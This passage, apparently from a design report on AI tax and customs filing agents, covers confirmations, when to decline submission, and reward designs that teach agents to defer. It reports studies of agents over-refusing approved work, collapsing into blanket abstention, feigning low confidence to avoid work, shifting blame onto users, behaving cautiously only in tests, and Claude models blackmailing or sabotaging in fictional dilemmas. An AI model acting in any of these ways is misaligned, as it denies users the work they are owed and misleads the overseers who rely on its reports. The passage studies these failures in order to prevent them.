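A blank field avoids suggesting a wrong answer, but in the experiment only 75% of people filled it in correctly, while 99% submitted the right figure when the form already contained it. Even if nobody ever corrected a wrong figure, having the agent fill in the field would produce more correct entries than leaving it blank, as long as the agent was right more than about 76% of the time (0.75/0.99 ≈ 0.76).

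The cut-off is probably higher for honest users, because some of the people who got the blank field wrong were cheating. If 95% of honest users would enter the right figure themselves, the agent should leave the field blank unless it is at least 96% sure. A cut-off that high makes sense for a fact the user can easily look up, such as a wage, but not for depreciation, which most users couldn't work out.

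#### Asking for a fact

The agent can get the same benefit in a conversation by asking for the fact itself. For example, it can ask "What amount is in box 1 of your wage statement?" instead of "Did you receive $38,400 in wages?", which the user might confirm without checking. The user has to look at the statement to give the amount, and the agent can compare the answer with its own reading. If the two differ, it should show the user both figures next to the image.

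The question should be about a fact the user knows, as in the earlier notice about the home office. It should also allow "I'm not sure" as an answer, which serves as the third choice that some of Magentic-UI's users wanted.

#### Ranking questions by the tax at stake

Users have limited patience, so the agent should ask the most important questions first. It can rank them by multiplying the chance that an entry is wrong by the amount the tax would change, in either direction. If it counted only the user's loss, errors in the user's favor would come last, because the penalty is usually a fraction of the unpaid tax. Van Dijk's results suggest that users also need the most help with those errors.

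Ranking by money covers only the doubts that the agent has noticed, so it doesn't replace the questions that almost every user should get, such as the one about foreign gifts.

### A worked sequence for one return

Suppose a freelancer also has a part-time job and pays 30% tax on any extra income. After reading the documents, the agent has four doubts:

| Doubt | Chance the agent's best guess is wrong | Tax at stake | Expected error | Question |
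|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone used the home office for anything else | 40% | $1,500 | $600 | Besides work, what did anyone use the spare room for last year? |
| Whether a client's $4,000 arrived in December or January | 20% | $1,200 | $240 | On what date did the payment reach you? |
| Whether wages were $38,400 or $33,400 | 10% | $1,500 | $150 | What amount is in box 1 of your wage statement? |
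| Whether a receipt for office supplies is for $80 or $50 | 10% | $9 | $0.90 | None |

The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Before doing any calculations, it asks the standard questions about household, sources of income and gifts from abroad. The freelancer lives alone, has no other income and received no gifts.
2. It leaves the first three doubtful fields blank and asks the three questions together, with the largest expected error first. It doesn't ask about the supplies, because the freelancer's time is worth more than $0.90.
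3. The freelancer answers that friends slept in the spare room in August, that the payment arrived on January 4, and that box 1 contains $33,400.
4. The agent removes the home-office deduction and enters the lower wage. It had already guessed that the payment belonged to the next year. A tax program calculates the return.
5. The agent shows the freelancer the complete return, with the three answers next to the entries they affect. It also shows the refund account, points out its guess about the receipt, and explains that it has not looked for income missing from the documents.
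6. The software locks the return. The freelancer reviews it and enters the PIN.
7. The software submits that version and checks that the IRS has accepted it. If an entry has to change before submission, the agent returns to step 5.

Suppose the agent had instead filled in its best guesses and asked the freelancer to approve the amount owed. It would have made two mistakes, overstating the wages by $5,000 and claiming a $5,000 deduction that the freelancer couldn't take. These errors would have roughly canceled out, so the amount owed would have looked right.

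### Whether a confirmation protects the user

A confirmation protects the user most when it leads them to correct a wrong entry. If the user approves everything without reading, asking won't fix any errors, so even a question that takes a few seconds wastes their time. Asking also creates a record that the user approved any mistakes in the filing.

Even where the law excuses users who took care, the value of that record depends on what the user did. The freelancer's three answers are evidence of a real effort to get the return right, which a single click on "Approve" would hardly show.

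The vendor may benefit from a confirmation whether or not the user understands it. It can point to the approval if the user complains, and a confirmation screen may remove the user's right under section 10 to undo an order. A developer who judged confirmations by how well they protected the company would therefore have little reason to find out whether users understood them.

A developer can avoid shifting blame unfairly by asking users to vouch only for what they know. The freelancer can confirm the price of a laptop and the date they bought it. If the agent chose the depreciation method, the developer should state this in the confirmation and not ask the freelancer to certify that the depreciation is correct. The freelancer's signature still covers the whole return, and they will owe any missing tax. But if the IRS rejects the method, the freelancer can show which facts they supplied and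 which decision the agent made. That could help them contest a penalty or seek compensation from the vendor.

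## Decline to submit, and offer another route

An agent should refuse to submit some filings even if comparing expected costs favors submission. There are five grounds for this, and each leaves the user another way forward:

| Ground | Why the agent should not submit | What it can offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| An essential fact is missing | The agent would have to invent it | A precise question, and an extension while the user finds out |
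| The user has not reviewed the filing | The user can't honestly declare that it is correct | The complete draft, and a reminder before the deadline |
| The agent lacks legal authority to file | The filing could be unlawful, as when an unlicensed service prepares an importer's customs entry | The documents, organized for a licensed professional |
| A claim falls below the legal minimum | Without a reasonable basis, even disclosing the claim to the IRS doesn't prevent a penalty | The return without the claim, or a professional's opinion |
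| The agent knows an entry is false | The user would sign a false declaration with the agent's help | The return with the true figure |

A fact is essential if the tax, or the need for a form, depends on it. A middle initial is not essential. The fourth ground covers arguments that courts have rejected, such as the claim that wages aren't income. The IRS can charge a $5,000 penalty for such arguments even if the taxpayer owes no more tax.

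### How much to decline

Often the agent needs to decline only one entry. If the student can't find out about the scholarship in time, the agent can leave out the tuition credit and file the rest. The student can generally claim the credit later by amending the return within three years. Leaving out an entry works only for claims that reduce the tax, because a return that omits doubtful income may be false.

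If the doubt affects the whole return, or the user hasn't reviewed it, the agent should decline to submit but finish as much of the draft as it can. The user can then take the draft to an accountant or file it themselves.

Declining the whole task makes sense when any further help would serve a fraud, such as a return built around an invented business. Even then, the agent should tell the user clearly that it has filed nothing and when the return is due. A user who wrongly believes the agent filed the return may not find out until the IRS sends a letter.

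### Stops that software can enforce

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that the usual ways of scoring agents teach them not to stop. An agent that guesses a missing value correctly gets full credit, while one that stops to ask may get none. They call the resulting tendency compliance bias.

Their remedy is informed abstention, a pause that blocks the agent's next action, names what is missing and leads to a specific next step. Three gaps justify a pause:

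- Specification: a required input is missing, such as the amount of the scholarship. The agent asks for it.
- Verification: the agent can't confirm something, such as whether the IRS accepted the return. It makes one limited check and, if that fails, hands the matter to a human.
- Authority: the user hasn't approved this particular binding action. The agent describes exactly what it will do and asks for approval.

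Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want software outside the model to make these checks before each action, because malicious text in a document can override a model's instructions but can't switch off separate software. The software also records the blocked action, the reason and what happened next, so that a developer can tell a justified pause from a crash.

They tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. The agent should have paused in 120 of the tasks, and in the other 24 the user had already supplied and approved everything. The table shows the share of hazardous tasks blocked, then the share of approved tasks completed, for four of the models.

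| Model | No policy | Written instructions only | Checks in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

Written instructions made GPT-4o refuse almost everything, including work the user had just approved. A tax agent that behaved this way would miss the deadline because it kept asking for confirmation.

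The software did much better, but the models in that condition were also told not to ask again once the user had approved an action, which may account for some of the improvement. The "no policy" prompt included an instruction to work efficiently and not delay, so it may exaggerate how readily models go ahead. There were only 24 approved tasks, so each one changes the second figure by about four percentage points.

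For filings, the larger limitation is that the software checks only for missing inputs and missing approvals. A wage misread as $38,400 passes because the field is filled. The software also cannot determine whether a legal claim has a reasonable basis or whether the user is lying, so declining on those grounds still depends on judgment.

### A deadline tomorrow and an unanswered question

Declining to submit can cost the user more than a wrong entry would. Suppose it is April 14 and a freelancer's tax return is complete except for a $20,000 deposit from a relative. The freelancer thinks it was a loan, which isn't taxable, but it may have been payment for work. The relative is travelling and won't reply for three weeks.

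The tax is $24,000 if the deposit was a loan and $30,000 if it was income. The freelancer has already paid $20,000, so the balance is either $4,000 or $10,000. The table uses an assumed interest rate of 7% a year and excludes any penalty for paying too little during the year.

| What the freelancer does | Cost if it was income | Cost if it was a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Files and pays three weeks late, without an extension | $500 penalty, about $40 interest | $200 penalty, about $16 interest |
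| Gets an extension and pays $10,000 now | None | None, but the IRS holds $6,000 until it pays a refund |
| Gets an extension and pays $4,000 now | $30 penalty, about $24 interest | None |
| Files now, treating it as a loan, pays $4,000, and amends in three weeks if that was wrong | About $24 interest | None |

A freelancer who can spare the money should get the extension and pay $10,000. Form 4868 gives individuals six more months to file but no more time to pay, so the payment should cover the worse outcome. The freelancer must also estimate the total tax on the form, and the IRS can void the extension if the estimate was unreasonable given what they knew.

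A smaller payment can also avoid the penalty. The IRS generally charges no late-payment penalty during the extension if the taxpayer paid at least 90% of the total tax by the original deadline and pays the rest with the return. Here, 90% is $27,000, so paying $7,000 now would be enough. The freelancer would still owe interest on the last $3,000 if the deposit was income.

Filing now and amending later may cost little more, but only if the freelancer remembers to amend. If they forget, the $6,000 understatement could bring a $1,200 penalty. An amended return generally avoids that penalty if the original wasn't fraudulent and the taxpayer files the correction before the IRS contacts them about an examination.

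The freelancer can sign the return's declaration if they honestly believe the deposit was a loan. If they don't believe the return is correct, planning to amend it later doesn't make signing it honest. Filing now makes most sense when the doubt is small and the user needs the return soon, perhaps for a mortgage application.

If the agent stops on April 14, the freelancer could lose $540. The agent should instead prepare the extension, explain the payment options, get the freelancer's approval for the extension and the payment, and check that the IRS has accepted both.

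### Customs entries that cannot wait

Importers have even less time. If no one makes entry within 15 days of the goods' arrival, they generally go into a warehouse at the importer's expense, and the government can sell them after six months. US customs law gives an importer four ways to deal with doubt or correct a mistake:

| Route | When to use it | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding ruling | Before importing | CBP decides the tariff code or another question, and applies the decision to goods that match the description | A ruling on a code often takes about 30 days, and it covers future shipments rather than one already at the port |
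| Reconciliation | When a figure is not yet final at entry | The importer enters its best estimate, marks it as provisional and supplies the final figure later, usually within 21 months | It is mainly for the goods' value, and covers tariff codes only in limited cases |
| Post-summary correction | After filing, but before CBP makes its final calculation of duty, called liquidation | The importer replaces the wrong data and pays or recovers the difference | The window generally closes 300 days after entry or 15 days before scheduled liquidation, whichever is earlier |
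| Prior disclosure | Before CBP opens a formal investigation, or before the importer knows of one | Without fraud, the penalty falls to interest on the unpaid duty | The importer must explain the violation and pay the missing duty |

The earlier $100,000 shipment was entered at 5% duty instead of 15%, so the importer still owes $10,000. With a prior disclosure, it would owe only interest on top of that, rather than a penalty of up to $20,000 for negligence. A post-summary correction does not automatically count as a prior disclosure, so an importer who fears a penalty should ask a customs lawyer whether it needs to file both.

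If the code is still in doubt, a broker may conclude that the one with the 15% duty rate has better support. The importer can then pay $15,000 and ask for a ruling before the next shipment. If CBP rules that the lower rate applies, a timely correction could recover $10,000. But an agent shouldn't choose the higher rate merely because it seems safer, because a wrong code can be a violation even when the importer overpays.

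### When an error comes to light after submission

Circular 230 requires a tax practitioner who learns of an error in a client's return to promptly tell the client about it and explain the consequences. It doesn't require the practitioner to tell the IRS. Customs brokers must also advise the client how to correct the error, and must keep a record of that advice. They must report to CBP only when they drop a client for intentionally trying to use them to defraud the government.

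These duties are a good model for an agent, even where they don't bind it. It should tell the user which entry is wrong, how much the tax or duty changes, what penalty could follow, how to correct the entry, and the deadline for doing so. It should report overpayments as promptly as underpayments, because the right to a refund expires.

The agent should not contact the tax authority on its own. It may be mistaken about the error, and users who feared being reported would probably share fewer documents, making their returns less accurate. It also should not amend a return without the user's approval. But if the user chooses not to correct an error, the agent must not carry the wrong figure into next year's return.

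An accountant may notice last year's mistake when the client returns, but an agent's work often ends when it submits the form, so the duty to tell users about errors falls partly on the developer. If the developer discovers in July that a formula was wrong, it should use its saved records to find every return that relied on the formula and notify those users. If it waits until they return next spring, they could owe months of interest and lose the chance to correct the error before the IRS finds it.

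### Whether the person who pays should decide

One view is that the agent should do as the user decides, since the user signs the filing and pays for its errors. On this view, refusing is paternalistic because a company that bears few of the consequences overrides the person who bears them. Taxpayers are entitled to take contested positions and argue for them. If a few companies supplied most agents and all refused to claim the same lawful deduction, many people would in practice lose it.

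OpenAI has given a similar reason for limiting its models' discretion. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the current Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society.

The opposing view is that the user isn't the only one who can lose money from an error, since other taxpayers bear the loss when the IRS misses an underpayment. The user's consent also counts for less when they don't understand the risk.

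#### A lawful but aggressive deduction

A freelance web designer wants to deduct a $10,000 data analysis course, which would save $3,000 in tax. Education is generally deductible if it improves skills the taxpayer already uses at work, but not if it qualifies them for a new trade. Suppose a professional concludes that the claim has a reasonable basis but lacks substantial authority.

Here the user should decide. The agent can address weak consent by explaining the risk, and it can give the IRS a fair chance to challenge the position by disclosing it on Form 8275. Refusing would mean deciding a legal dispute against the freelancer before any court had considered it.

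The agent can reasonably insist on the disclosure. A paid preparer risks a penalty for an undisclosed position that lacks substantial authority, and an agent doing the same work should meet at least the same standard. If the freelancer objects, the agent can hand over the draft and leave the filing to them.

#### A false deduction

Suppose the freelancer with the home office admits that friends slept in the spare room, but tells the agent to claim the deduction anyway. The agent should refuse the entry and offer to file without it, even if the freelancer understands the rule and accepts the risk of a penalty. The freelancer can't consent on behalf of the taxpayers who would make up the missing $1,500. Understanding the rule also makes the freelancer's position worse, since knowingly signing a false return can be a crime.

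The decision is harder when a user changes an answer after learning how it affects the deduction. The freelancer might say that the friends slept in the living room after all, or that the desk occupies a separate part of the room that nobody else used. Either could be true, and the second could support a smaller deduction. Under Circular 230, practitioners may generally rely on what a client tells them without checking it, but must make reasonable inquiries if it seems wrong or contradicts something they know. An agent should likewise ask about the contradiction and keep both answers in its record. It can proceed if the freelancer gives a plausible explanation, and should otherwise leave the deduction out.

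### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, favors warning users over overruling them. According to the October 29, 2026 version, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want "as a decision the user has already made".

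That supports filing the course deduction after an explanation. It doesn't require the agent to claim the false home office, because OpenAI also sets limits that users can't override and asks its models to minimize harm and be honest. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the new Model Spec includes being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

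*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Spec's example of an action where errors have serious consequences: an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. A tax agent could likewise ask before submitting a return whose refund account has changed. Under the Spec, models must also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise.

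However, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the broader principle of controlling side effects from the level only OpenAI can set to one users can override. This is another reason to use software to enforce the points where a tax agent must stop, since an impatient user might talk the model out of stopping.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. It should also take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

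The constitution is most specific about how to decline. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it says Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude may withhold its reasons, but it must make clear that it isn't helping, and it must not secretly do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. An agent that quietly dropped the home-office deduction and presented the return as complete would break this rule.

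When an agent declines to submit a filing, it should nearly always explain why. A freelancer who is told only that the agent won't submit their tax return can't tell whether they need to find a receipt, call an accountant or correct a false entry before the deadline.

These documents describe how the models are meant to behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that developers and users can change. A developer who builds a tax agent on one of these models still has to test whether it refuses to file the false deduction and files the aggressive one.

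## Train the agent to defer when the stakes call for it

The usual way of training a model teaches it to guess rather than defer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, any other response earns 0, and the agent has a 30% chance of guessing correctly whether a scholarship covered the student's tuition. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

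*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, however unsure the model is. It also finds that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", so training a model to abstain may lower its published scores.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. Training that scored an abstention the same as an error raised accuracy from 48.8% to 60.3%, but the model almost stopped abstaining and still got 39.5% of the questions wrong.

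### Derive the penalty from the threshold

A developer can prevent this by making a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. As explained earlier, if a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs λ points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). To get a chosen threshold *t*, the developer sets that fraction equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

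λ = *t*/(1 − *t*)

An error therefore costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes this rule for tests but gives a penalty of 2 points for 75%, which actually matches a threshold of 67%.)

In a filing, the agent usually asks the user instead of abstaining. For the freelancer's possible $6,000 underpayment, asking about a fact is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 1%. The exact threshold for submitting without asking is 98.96% confidence, so a wrong entry loses 95 points for every point a right one earns. The dollar amounts give the same ratio. A right entry saves the user a $10 question. A wrong one costs $1,200, while asking would have cut the expected cost to $250, so failing to ask costs $950, which is 95 times the $10 saved.

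According to the paper, penalties based on real harm are impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the problem and the user. Developers of tax agents have an easier task, since the law sets many of the amounts a user owes for an error.

### What three-way rewards achieve

Wei and colleagues also trained the model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% before training to 19.4%, and accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

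The gains carried over to other question sets. On three sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 49–73% to 15–25%, and on school mathematics it fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. On the hardest factual set, though, the model answered only 15% correctly and abstained on most of the rest. An agent that abstained this often on unfamiliar forms would be safe but not very useful.

Giving the model half a point for abstaining reduced wrong answers further, to 15.8%, but raised abstentions from 24% to 34%, which Wei and colleagues consider excessive. With that reward, however, the model gains from answering only when it is more than 75% confident, so it should abstain more. Whether it abstains too much depends on how much harm an error does, and their overall measure counts an error as only 1 point.

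*Honesty over Accuracy* tested larger penalties for wrong answers. On hard mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 points cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. Right answers fell from about 89% to 63%, so the model lost roughly three right answers for each error it avoided. That is worthwhile when the penalty for an error is 10 points, but not when it is 1. The same trade-off appeared on medical questions, including a set the model had not trained on.

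### Why a steep penalty can stop learning

A penalty of 95 points could teach the agent to ask about everything. In the logic-puzzle experiments in *Honesty over Accuracy*, a penalty of 10 raised the abstention rate on easy puzzles to 97% before it fell back to 10%. At a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether.

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a large penalty for errors can make an agent defer too often. Suppose an untrained tax agent is right on 90% of entries, earning 1 point for each correct entry and losing 95 for each error. If it answers everything, it averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 95 = −8.6 points per entry. The agent should learn to keep answering the entries it is sure of, but if the same internal signal controls whether it answers many kinds of entry, lowering that signal suppresses good answers too. The agent then attempts fewer entries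 and has less to learn from.

Developers often add a penalty to the reward to keep a model close to its original behavior. Che and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, this restraint weakens along with the reward signal. The average score rises from −8.6 towards zero as the agent learns to refuse everything, so the developer sees what looks like improvement. Within ten training steps, language models in their experiments stopped answering questions they could still solve.

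A smaller penalty doesn't always keep a model from abstaining too much. *KARL* (2026) describes a collapse into abstention under the ordinary scores of 1, 0 and −1. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts get the same score and it learns nothing more from that question.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) models training as a race between getting better at the task and learning to abstain. The model can stop attempting answers before it is accurate enough for answering to earn more reward than abstaining. A developer could therefore first train the agent to prepare returns accurately and give it a reliable tax program, and only then raise the penalty for errors in stages. No published experiment appears to have tried this proposal on tax returns.

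#### When the algorithm cancels the penalty

Some training algorithms remove much of the difference between a small penalty and a large one. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. It subtracts their average score from each score, then divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary.

Suppose the agent asks the user in seven of eight attempts and enters a wrong figure in the eighth. After this adjustment, the wrong entry scores about −2.65 whether the penalty was 1, 9 or 95. A correct entry would have scored about +2.65. When entries are this rare, the agent therefore learns to enter a figure whenever it is more than 50% sure, whatever threshold the developer intended.

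A developer can avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation, but then a few large penalties can dominate training. For example, if an agent gets an entry right 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no error. Each remaining group contains at least one error that outweighs 95 right answers.

### Reward honest confidence

Another approach is to reward the agent for stating its confidence accurately, and let ordinary software decide when to ask. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes giving a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracting a Brier penalty, the squared gap between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 points and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

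If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model gets the highest average reward by stating *p* as its confidence. That average is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some other ways of scoring confidence would encourage deliberate errors. Under a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 points on average, even if the agent reported its confidence honestly. The agent would score higher by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0. Under the Brier penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average and remains the better choice.

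Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that required combining facts from several passages, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on those questions and on six other sets:

| Training | Calibration error, same kind of question | Calibration error, new subjects | Accuracy, same kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 39.7% |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 63.0% |
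| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 | 62.1% |

The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On new subjects it roughly halved the error, but the remaining error averaged 21 percentage points, which is far too large for a threshold of 99%. A developer who trains an agent on income tax should therefore recalibrate it before using it for customs entries.

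Che and colleagues also recommend training the agent to report its confidence and applying the threshold only once the agent is deployed. During training, the agent always gives an answer and a confidence figure, so it can't give up on a question. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration, and the models answered more questions.

The confidence figures can be too coarse to show when the agent should defer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained this way gave only multiples of 10%. Software can't use such figures to separate entries that are 99% likely to be right from those that are 95% likely. The developer would need finer evidence, such as whether two independent readings of a wage statement agree.

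Testing a 99% threshold also takes a lot of data. A developer has to check about 300 entries that meet the threshold, and find no errors, to be reasonably sure that no more than 1% of such entries are wrong.

### Vary the stakes during training

An agent that always faces the same penalty may learn a fixed level of caution instead of weighing the stakes. Early attempts to vary the penalty had little success. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stated a random threshold in the prompt for each training question, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the abstention rate of a model trained on several penalties varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across models trained separately for each penalty.

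He and colleagues got one model to respond more strongly. They stopped dividing scores by the standard deviation and gradually shrank all the scores for high thresholds during training. By the end, a right answer earned 1 − *t* points and an error lost *t*. This leaves the threshold unchanged because both scores shrink by the same factor. With a threshold of 98.96%, a right answer would earn about 0.01 points and an error would lose 0.99.

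As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller of the researchers' two models went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight sets of questions. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but at 90% it was still less accurate than requested. The researchers trained on thresholds up to 90% and tested up to 95%, where the model still responded to the threshold. They did not test the 99% that the freelancer's question requires.

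For a filing agent, a developer could vary the circumstances that determine the threshold. Each row below assumes a $10 question:

| Case | Ask when the chance of error is above | Points lost for an error |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, with $1,200 at stake | 1.0% | 95 |
| The same fact, for a user who would have to borrow, so $3,000 is at stake | 0.4% | 239 |
| A fact, with $60 at stake | 21% | 3.8 |
| A point of law the user is unlikely to know, with $1,200 at stake | 8.3% | 11 |

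The developer should change one circumstance at a time between cases. With a 5% chance of error, the agent should ask the user about the fact when $1,200 is at stake but not when $60 is. It shouldn't ask this user about the law in either case, but it may need a professional if the doubt grows. If the agent asks in every case, it has learned to ask whenever it is unsure, regardless of the stakes. The developer should then test the agent on amounts and kinds of user that were not in the training data.

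This use of tax stakes is a proposal. *TIAR* (2026) instead adapts training to the difficulty of each question, without any stated risk. That is simpler, but an agent can't tell from difficulty alone whether a user could afford the penalty.

### Practise with simulated users

An agent also has to learn which question to ask. A developer can train it with a simulated user, usually another language model, that is given facts missing from the documents. DAPLab's TaxLab includes a simulated taxpayer like this, built to test agents. Using it for training is a proposal, and a developer who did so would need separate cases for testing.

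An agent trained with an overly helpful simulated user learns bad habits. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), agents rewarded for obtaining useful information learned to repeat questions such as whether the user had anything else to add, because the simulated user responded by revealing the next fact. A real freelancer asked the same question probably wouldn't think to mention wedding gifts from abroad. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

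An incompetent simulated user causes a different problem by teaching the agent to ask less often. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) replaced the model playing the user with a much smaller one, whose answers were less reliable. The trained agent then asked for clarification on only 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%, because asking was less rewarding when the answers often didn't help.

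Real users also leave things out. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, imitated this by removing sentences from the simulated user replies that agents saw while booking restaurants, hotels and trains. With 40% of sentences hidden, one trained agent's success rate fell from 85.5% to 74.6%. Ordinary training with such users did not reliably help. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap but barely changed its success rate.

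Training worked better when the agent wrote down, before each action, what the task needed, what was missing and how it was trying to fill the gap. The training algorithm used these notes to compare different actions taken in the same situation, so that a useful question got its own credit. For the smaller of two models, this raised the success rate with incomplete replies from 72.0% to 76.8%. The gains were smaller on some retail tasks. A tax agent could keep similar notes for each form, such as "tuition: known; scholarship: missing; ask the student".

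*MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users to behave in 13 realistic ways, including keeping preferences to themselves, changing what they want and refusing to answer clarifying questions. Its cases come from customer support. For tax, a developer could add users who misremember amounts, don't know the law, or can't afford a professional.

### Teach the reasons for asking

Examples of good behavior may not be enough. If every example shows an agent asking about a scholarship, the agent may learn to ask about scholarships rather than to ask whenever it lacks an important fact that the user knows.

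*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before training, it misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the model had behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

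In a very different set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of cases that resembled the test. The quality of the reasoning mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

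Training on cases close to the test also made the test score misleading, because the score improved while results on separate audits did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

These experiments involved serious misconduct rather than uncertain tax entries, so they are only indirect evidence about asking questions. A developer could apply the same idea by training a model to advise a bookkeeper who is tempted to guess about a client's scholarship before a deadline. The model would explain who pays if the guess is wrong, what the client could supply, and when a question isn't worth the client's time. The developer could then test whether the agent asks sensible questions about customs entries, which were absent from the training data.

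Anthropic has proposed a related method, model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents explaining the rules and their purpose before showing it examples. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of Claude 4's misbehavior to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chats. They found that adding tools to the training tasks helped, even when the tasks didn't need them. A tax agent should therefore practise asking while it uses tax software, as well as in conversation.

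### How trained deference goes wrong

An agent that asks about everything may score well if the reward doesn't penalize questions. It will ask users about figures that are clear in their documents, and their answers will rarely change the return. Bao and colleagues' agents had a related weakness, marking about half of the details they had already received as missing. The reward should include a penalty for each question, and some training cases should contain all the necessary information from the start.

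An agent can also learn to ask questions to shift blame to the user. If the reward doesn't penalize errors that the user approved, the agent gains by asking a freelancer to confirm a depreciation method they can't judge. Signs of this include vague questions, requests to approve legal conclusions, and errors concentrated in entries that the user confirmed. The developer should score the final return against the correct one, whether or not the user approved it. Some simulated users should agree with anything, so that their approval doesn't improve the agent's score.

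An agent might state low confidence to avoid difficult work, such as reading a long lease, if it loses little reward by handing the entry back. Damani and colleagues' reward offers limited protection against this, because an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success earns on average only 0.04 points more than a deliberate error with 0% confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that a right answer with the lowest confidence can score no better than a wrong one, and proposes a reward that always scores right answers higher. A developer can detect avoidance by requiring an answer to every question and checking the entries the agent claimed not to know. If it gets most of them right, it has been avoiding work. In a test of this kind by He and colleagues, their smaller model scored 57.4%, close to the 58.2% of a model trained only to answer correctly.

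A user impatient for a refund may insist that the agent enter a doubtful deduction. If training rewards satisfied users or finished returns, the agent may learn to give in. The developer can simulate one user who only repeats the demand and another who produces a new receipt. The agent should change the entry only for the user with the receipt. It should accept a user's decision not to pay for a referral, but that decision doesn't make the deduction more likely to be valid.

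If the training cases look like the tests, the agent may be cautious only in tests. It could ask about every missing fact in a neat practice return and still guess when a real user uploads forty disordered files. The main sign of this problem is a gap between the agent's results on familiar cases and its results on cases with different forms, tools and users. Kutasov and colleagues' results show why better scores on familiar cases can hide the problem.

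Developers can also undo this training by running the agent again whenever it abstains. *Honesty over Accuracy* presents rerunning as a way to get more answers. On its logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%, but wrong answers rose too. If the agent stopped because information about a scholarship was missing, rerunning it only gives it more chances to guess.

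### What developers have tried on real returns

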